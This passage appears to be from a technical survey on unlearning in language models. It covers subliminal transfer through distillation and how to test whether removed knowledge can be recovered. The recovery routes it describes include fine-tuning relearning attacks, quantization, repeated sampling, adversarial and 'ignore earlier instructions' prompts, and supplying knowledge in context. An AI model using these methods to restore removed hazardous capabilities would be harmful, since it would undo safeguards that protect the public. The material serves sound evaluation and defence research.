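A teacher's predictions on retained text can also pass on the knowledge meant to be forgotten. In a preliminary arithmetic experiment, the same team removed the forget questions from the distillation text instead of unlearning the teacher, and the student still became good at answering them. A teacher that knows multiplication likely gives some probability to products even when the question asks for a sum. Filtering the text this way did work for removing Korean, which has little in common with English.

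In stranger cases, known as subliminal learning, a student picks up a trait from outputs that seem unrelated to it. *Bitter Lessons* presents the research on this as reassuring, because early experiments found such transfer only when teacher and student started from the same weights. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) found in controlled experiments that transfer strictly required shared starting weights, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that preferences could pass between language models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and even architectures.

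Capabilities can also pass in this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student learned part of a numerical task by training on a teacher's probabilities for text without digits. When it trained on words sampled from the teacher instead, it learned nothing useful about the task. This suggests that copying full probabilities, as UNDO does, is riskier than training on sampled words. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) also found that students picked up knowledge of domains absent from their training data, though later distillation easily erased it.

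None of these experiments started with a teacher that had been through unlearning. In Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment, the best students relearned about as slowly as the filtered model, so not much can have passed through the English text. UNDO calls for more caution than distillation into a new network, because its student starts with part of the teacher's weights. Even if subliminal learning turns out to require shared weights, UNDO partly meets that condition.

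### Distilling back into the original weights

Other recent methods use distillation to unlearn without giving the student new weights. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) corrects a model's predictions using two auxiliary models, then fine-tunes the original model to copy the corrected predictions. Lee and colleagues' matching experiment suggests that such a student would relearn quickly. *DUET* (2026) trains a student to copy a teacher whose prompt tells it to refuse certain questions. Unlike the teacher, the student kept refusing questions about *Harry Potter* when a prompt told it to ignore earlier instructions, but this result doesn't show whether the refusals would survive fine-tuning.

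Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, use damage and repair to estimate what the ideal teacher would predict. Their method, SHIFT, copies the model, moves the copy's weights halfway back to their values before fine-tuning, and briefly retrains the copy on the retain set. It then doubles the resulting change in predictions and trains the original model towards these extrapolated predictions on forget text. On TOFU, the estimate covered about 80 per cent of the gap between the original model and one that had never trained on the forget answers. The unlearned model also stayed close to that reference model under relearning attacks, although the original model had learned TOFU's facts only during fine-tuning.

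SHIFT assumes that the developer knows the whole forget set. In Luong and Chen's own linear approximation, repeated rounds lead to the same model as training on the retain set, which includes any forget data that nobody has found.

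## Testing whether the capability can be recovered

Fine-tuning on forget data can raise a model's score by undoing whatever was suppressing knowledge that is still in the weights, or by teaching the model that knowledge again. Only the first case shows that unlearning failed.

Suppose a model has forgotten the year the World Health Organization was founded. If a tester fine-tunes it on a text that gives the year, and the model then answers "1948", this doesn't show whether the fact was still in the weights before fine-tuning. Measuring how fast the model learned the answer helps only if the tester knows how fast a model without the fact would have learned it.

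### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether facts remain in a model's weights after unlearning. They collected independent facts, so that knowing some gives no help in guessing the others, and split them at random into two sets, T and V. They made the model unlearn both sets, then fine-tuned it on T and tested it on V. Nothing in T gives away the answers in V, so if the model answers V well, the answers must still have been in its weights. Fine-tuning on T can recover the facts in V because unlearning tends to suppress all the facts in the same way, and reversing the suppression for T also reverses it for V.

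The test approximates a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after ordinary training, and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the answer if

$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0,$$

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the organization had been founded in 1949 and the training data had said so, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different. Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model. High accuracy on V after the attack means that it is well above zero, while low accuracy only suggests that it is small.

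Deeb and Roger used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from its ordinary training: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions grouped into broad subjects, and a version of WMDP without questions that share information. For each they used 628 questions for T and 157 for V. The model unlearned the facts as plain sentences, but the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions. They compared gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that lowered retained accuracy by no more than 5 per cent. Their measure was

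$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}.$$

It was at least 88 per cent for every method on all three sets. Stronger unlearning did not help much. Even when RMU was so strong that retained accuracy fell to 25 per cent, retraining brought back most of the accuracy on the years.

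The recovery rate does not correct for guessing. If the original model scores 65 per cent on four-option questions, a model that knows nothing would have a recovery rate of 38 per cent. A rate of 88 per cent would still mean that the unlearned model had regained about 80 per cent of the original's lead over guessing. The 88 per cent result became the standard evidence that the unlearning methods of 2024 mainly hid knowledge rather than removing it.

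The results differed for facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger trained the model on invented names with random years of birth before unlearning. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but below 35 per cent for the other two methods. A model that had never learned the years of birth scored at most 31.2 per cent after the same retraining, so if the original model knew nearly all of them, the other two methods left the model close to that control. TOFU's fictitious authors also enter the model only through fine-tuning, so a good result on TOFU may be weak evidence that a method removes knowledge from pretraining.

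Deeb and Roger also tested whether the attack can recover knowledge that has been hidden fact by fact. They taught a model the birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then changed only the second half so that the model would fail on some people's birthdays but still give other people's. The knowledge was still there because the layers that held it had not changed. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and retraining raised it to 83 per cent. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the attack could still miss facts if a method hid each one in a different part of the network.

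### Changes that relearning reverses slowly

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used the same split to study why knowledge returns so easily. They collected the vectors that Llama-3.1-8B computes on forget text and found their principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest.

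Unlearning changed the vectors mostly along the dominant directions, and retraining on T often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change. It reversed much less of the change along the minor directions. In the paper's linear approximation, the share of the change along direction k that an attacker reverses in s steps is

$$R_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,s},$$

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. If cσ_k² is 0.1 for a dominant direction, 50 steps reverse 99 per cent of the change. If it is 0.001 for a minor direction, the same 50 steps reverse 5 per cent.

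Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the dominant part of each vector before computing the forget term, so training has to act on the rest. They combined it with two earlier techniques. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of the MLP layers away from their original direction on forget text. Collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR) filters common directions out of the gradients. The table shows accuracy on V, measured as the average probability of the right option, before and after retraining on T. It also includes sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), one of the methods Lee and colleagues compared with UNDO.

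| Method | Cybersecurity, before (%) | Cybersecurity, after (%) | Biology, before (%) | Biology, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | not tested | 64.0 | not tested |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 | 28.5 | 25.9 | 31.4 |
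| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

The best combinations stay close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, while the model's MMLU score barely changes. This is far better than the 2024 results. Most of the improvement comes from CIR, and on cybersecurity the combination with SAM did better than the one with MCU. But when Xiao and colleagues compared checkpoints with nearly the same accuracy before the attack, adding MCU to the CIR combination lowered accuracy after the attack from 38.9 to 32.6 per cent on cybersecurity and from 29.6 to 25.4 per cent on biology.

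V contained only about 41 cybersecurity questions and 29 biology questions (a fifth of 203 and 144), which limits what these differences can show. Xiao and colleagues also chose the number of directions to remove by looking for low accuracy after the attack. Most settings gave similar results, but removing only two directions for biology gave an accuracy of 36.7 per cent, worse than leaving MCU out.

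The original model was scored only before retraining. After gradient ascent and retraining, one model reached 69.0 per cent on biology, above the original's 64.0. Retraining on T must therefore add something beyond recovery, such as practice with the format, or information that T and V share. Retraining the original model as well, as Deeb and Roger did, would have shown how much it adds.

The formula implies that a longer attack would reverse the minor changes too. With the numbers above, 5,000 steps would reverse 99 per cent of them. Xiao and colleagues argue that this would not happen in practice, because the minor directions hold details specific to each example, and the gradients from different examples cancel out. Their hardest test partly supports this. They gave the attacker the original model and trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original's internal activations on T. Accuracy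 on V reached only 28.7 per cent for cybersecurity and 28.0 per cent for biology. A real attacker who had the original model would just use it, but this test is more demanding than ordinary fine-tuning.

### Settings that change the verdict

The most obvious setting in an attack is the amount of forget text. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much to attack their filtered models as was used in the attack on GRAM. Roland and colleagues describe the GRAM attack as a model of a limited adversary. Two methods can look equal at a single budget even if one would fail with slightly more text, so a curve of forget loss against tokens, like the one Shilov and colleagues drew for SGTM, is more informative.

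The learning rate can also affect whether fine-tuning recovers the capability. A rate that is too low barely changes the model, and one that is too high damages its other abilities. Some defences make fine-tuning difficult at ordinary settings. Deeb and Roger tested one such defence, representation noising, with many learning rates and training lengths. At the best of these settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

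Testers must also decide whether to mix retain data into the attack. Fine-tuning only on virology papers can make a model worse at ordinary language, which it needs to answer questions about virology. Adding general text prevents this and repairs the overall damage from unlearning, but it leaves less of a fixed training budget for the forget data. Cloud and colleagues' result on virology changed with the mixture. An attacker can choose whichever mixture works best, so a tester should try several.

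The last setting is which checkpoint to score. Accuracy on forget questions often rises and then falls as the model starts to memorise the attack data, so testers usually report the best checkpoint. This rightly favours the attacker, but it also inflates scores through luck. A model that guesses on 157 four-option questions will score 25 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The best of six independent attempts would average about 29 per cent. Xiao and colleagues reduce this effect by averaging over several epochs (passes through the attack data) before taking the maximum. Testers can also choose the checkpoint using half of the test questions and score it on the other half.

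### Comparing with a model that never saw the data

Deeb and Roger's split only works for facts that are independent of each other. They say it can't test coding, for example, because practice on some problems helps with others. The same is true of much of virology, where training on a paper about one virus helps a model predict papers about another. So some of the improvement on held-out text is normal learning. The only way to measure how much is to run the same attack on a model that never trained on the forget data.

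That model also needs the same general ability as the unlearned one. Suppose that a tester fine-tunes four models on the same forget text, with these results:

| Model | General test (%) | Forget test before (%) | Forget test after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 80 | 82 |
| Unlearned | 60 | 30 | 55 |
| Never saw the forget data, fully trained | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Never saw the forget data, stopped early | 60 | 30 | 40 |

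Deeb and Roger's recovery rate would be 55/82, or 67 per cent, which suggests that most of the knowledge survived. But the fully trained reference model reached 50 per cent with no knowledge to recover. Subtracting its score gives

$$\frac{55-50}{82-50}\approx 0.16,$$

and now the unlearning looks nearly complete.

This second figure understates how much knowledge survived, because unlearning damaged the model and a weaker model generally learns less from the same text. The reference model that stopped early is equally weak, and it reached only 40 per cent. Compared with that model, the recovered share is (55 − 40)/(82 − 40), or about 36 per cent, so general damage had hidden more than half of the surviving knowledge.

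Shilov and colleagues made this kind of comparison for SGTM, using models trained only partway on filtered data. Few others have done so, partly because it takes a lot of compute.

### Recovery without training on the forget data

Many attackers can't change a model's weights. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested how much these attackers could get from unlearned models through prompts. They made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget two of TOFU's fictitious authors, who are covered by 40 questions. A second model wrote eight kinds of adversarial prompt for each question and reworded those that failed. A third model scored how much of the correct answer each response revealed. They counted responses scoring above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 as leaks.

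The experiments tested NPO, RMU and two variants of NPO. SimNPO simplifies NPO's objective, and AltPO also rewards plausible alternative answers. A forget quality near 1 means there is no clear difference between the unlearned model and one that never saw the authors it was meant to forget.

| Method | Forget quality | Responses that leaked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | not given | 87.5 |
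| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 |

The three methods with a forget quality above 0.91 leaked only 12 to 15 points less than the model that had unlearned nothing. In their summary, Gupta and colleagues give a range of 72.8 to 84.3 per cent for methods with high forget quality, but the upper figure is for RMU, which had a lower forget quality.

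The rates probably overstate how much the models retained. Gupta and colleagues checked ten of the scores by hand, and the judge was right about seven. In two cases it counted a false answer as a leak. One response, which gave an author's parents the wrong occupations, scored 0.739, higher than some correct responses. A model never trained on the authors would also make up plausible answers, and some would count as leaks. TOFU makes such a model easy to train, so running the same prompts on it would show how much of the 73 per cent is real leakage. Some of it certainly is, because several responses repeated the reference answer word for word.

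The same study tested plain questions in seven other languages, and under 3 per cent of the responses passed its threshold for a leak. This result is harder to interpret because the threshold used ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. If the reference answer was in English, a correct answer in Arabic or Japanese could score zero.

Ordinary fine-tuning can bring back unlearned knowledge. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned models on unrelated topics and on the retain data used during unlearning. Of the methods they compared, only JensUn, after 400 steps of unlearning, showed little recovery. If a company lets customers fine-tune its model, one of them could therefore undo the unlearning without meaning to. Recovery of this kind is also good evidence that the knowledge was only suppressed, because text that contains none of the forgotten facts can't teach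 them.

Asking the same question many times can also reveal knowledge that a single answer doesn't. Suppose an unlearned model gives the correct answer 5 per cent of the time and a model that never learned the fact gives it 0.5 per cent of the time. In 50 independent attempts, the first model has a 92 per cent chance of giving the correct answer at least once, and the second has a 22 per cent chance. Singh and colleagues' test with many rewordings relies on the same effect. An attacker still has to recognise which of the 50 answers is correct, which is easy for a password that can be tried on a website but hard for a step in a laboratory procedure.

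Storing an unlearned model's weights at lower precision, as developers routinely do to save memory, can be enough to restore the forgotten knowledge. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) first reported this. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), unlearned models kept on average about 13 per cent of the original model's knowledge of the news articles in MUSE. With 4-bit weights, they kept about 54 per cent.

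The explanation, which *QUAIL* (2026) sets out, is that quantization rounds each weight to one of a few values, and unlearning often moves a weight too little to change the value it rounds to. With N bits, the gap between neighbouring values is

$$\Delta=\frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{2^N}.$$

If the weights run from −1 to 1, rounding them to 4 bits leaves a gap of 0.125 between the values they can take. A weight that unlearning moved from 0.300 to 0.310 rounds to 0.25 both before and after, so rounding cancels the change. At 8 bits, the gap is about 0.008 and the two weights round to different values. If the weights are spread evenly between the values available at 4 bits, a change of 0.01 survives rounding only 8 per cent of the time.

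Knowledge that reappears after the weights are rounded must have been in them already. Passing the rounding test is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* proposes a larger learning rate on selected weights, which makes the changes to them large enough to survive rounding, but such changes can still leave knowledge that fine-tuning would recover.

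### Test data with the same gaps as the labels

All these tests need forget data, and scarce labels affect the test data as well as the training data. Suppose a developer's classifier recognises virology in journal articles but misses it in forum posts. The developer removes what the model learned from the journals, then tests the model on other journal articles the classifier found. The model fails on them and resists relearning, but everything it learned from the forum posts is intact. Splitting the labelled data into T and V doesn't help, because neither half contains a forum post.

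Published experiments mostly assume that the test labels are correct. When Roland and colleagues hid half of GRAM's labels, they still tested on data from the same four labelled domains. The researchers who hid labels for Spanish or forest stories also knew which test stories belonged to the forget set. These experiments measure how well a method works with missing training labels when researchers can still identify the forget data perfectly, which a developer with scarce labels cannot do.

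Wrong test labels can also make a good method look bad. If only 44 per cent of the test texts are really forget data, and a method raises the loss on those by 0.5 without affecting the harmless ones, the average loss rises by only 0.22. In the Wikipedia experiment, biology inside an article filed under medicine counted as knowledge to keep. A method that removed this biology would have seemed to damage the model's knowledge of medicine.

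The direct remedy is to check a random sample of the text that the classifier passed as harmless, but very little of that text is forget data. In the earlier example, where 1 per cent of the corpus was forget data and the filter had 98 per cent recall, about one in 5,000 of the remaining tokens belonged to the forget set. If documents are of similar length, a reviewer would have to read about 500,000 to find 100 that the filter missed.

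It takes less work to build the test from a source that doesn't depend on the classifier. Subject experts can list the topics and skills the model should lack and write questions about each, as they did for WMDP. Their list may also have gaps, though probably different ones from the classifier's. A developer can also leave a whole kind of content unlabelled, such as all forum posts or one family of viruses, train with the remaining labels, and test on the omitted kind. Unlike hiding labels at random, this would show whether absorption or any other mechanism extends to kinds of content that weren't labelled.

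### Knowledge that the user supplies

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, raise an objection that applies even to a model that never saw the forget data. Language models can learn from their prompts, so a user can give the model the missing knowledge and have it reason from there. Shumailov and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, call this "ununlearning". If M is the original model, M̂ is the model after unlearning and X̂ is the forgotten material, their claim is that a suitable prompt can make

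$$\hat M(\text{prompt}+\hat X)\approx M(\hat X).$$

One example is a model that is meant to have no concept of a tiger. It still has the concept of a cat, as well as "big" and "striped", which it needs to describe a zebra. A user can restore the missing concept in one sentence by explaining that a tiger is a big striped cat. The developer could prevent this by removing "striped" as well, but then the model could no longer describe zebras. The same problem arises with explosives, because some of the chemistry used to make them is also useful in school lessons.

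The paper contains no experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues' results with abstracts in the prompt support its argument. How much the objection weakens the case for unlearning depends on how much the user has to supply. A user can supply a definition in one sentence, but growing a virus takes many facts and a good deal of practical detail, and a user who could write all that into a prompt would hardly need the model. The objection applies more strongly to such skills if the model can search for the material itself, or if its context is long enough to hold a textbook.

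Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They don't think filtering is enough, because a user can split a dangerous request into parts that each look harmless. A refusal can even help an attacker by confirming which recipe is dangerous. Filters also protect only models that the developer runs, since anyone who has the weights can run the model without them. Removing knowledge is therefore still useful for models whose weights are released, even though a prompt can restore some of it. The argument covers dangerous uses but not privacy requests to delete a person's data.

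A relearning test without context estimates what the weights contain, while a test with relevant documents in the prompt estimates what a well-informed user could do with the model. A developer who cares about misuse needs both results.

### What a passed test establishes

Failing a recovery test is almost conclusive evidence that a model kept some of the capability. If it regains more than an equally able model that was never trained on the data, the extra capability must have come from its weights. Passing shows only that the attacks in the test recovered no extra capability, on the kinds of content tested and within the margin of error. For Deeb and Roger's two runs of 157 questions, that margin was up to 5.5 percentage points for one model's accuracy, and so up to about 8 points for the difference between two models. A model could therefore pass while keeping enough knowledge to answer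 several more questions in every hundred.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* concludes that none of the methods it reviewed achieves true forgetting, and that the usual benchmarks detect suppression well but can't certify removal. A stronger test would plot the recovered capability against the number of tokens used for retraining, for both the tested model and the matched reference model. If the two curves match up to 100 million tokens, the developer can say that the original training gives an attacker no measurable advantage up to that point.

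How far the curve needs to go depends on how people will use the model. If they can only send it prompts through an interface, the results on prompts and supplied documents matter most, and the developer can correct a weakness found later. Once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw them, and attackers can keep trying to recover the capability with more data and better methods than the tester had.
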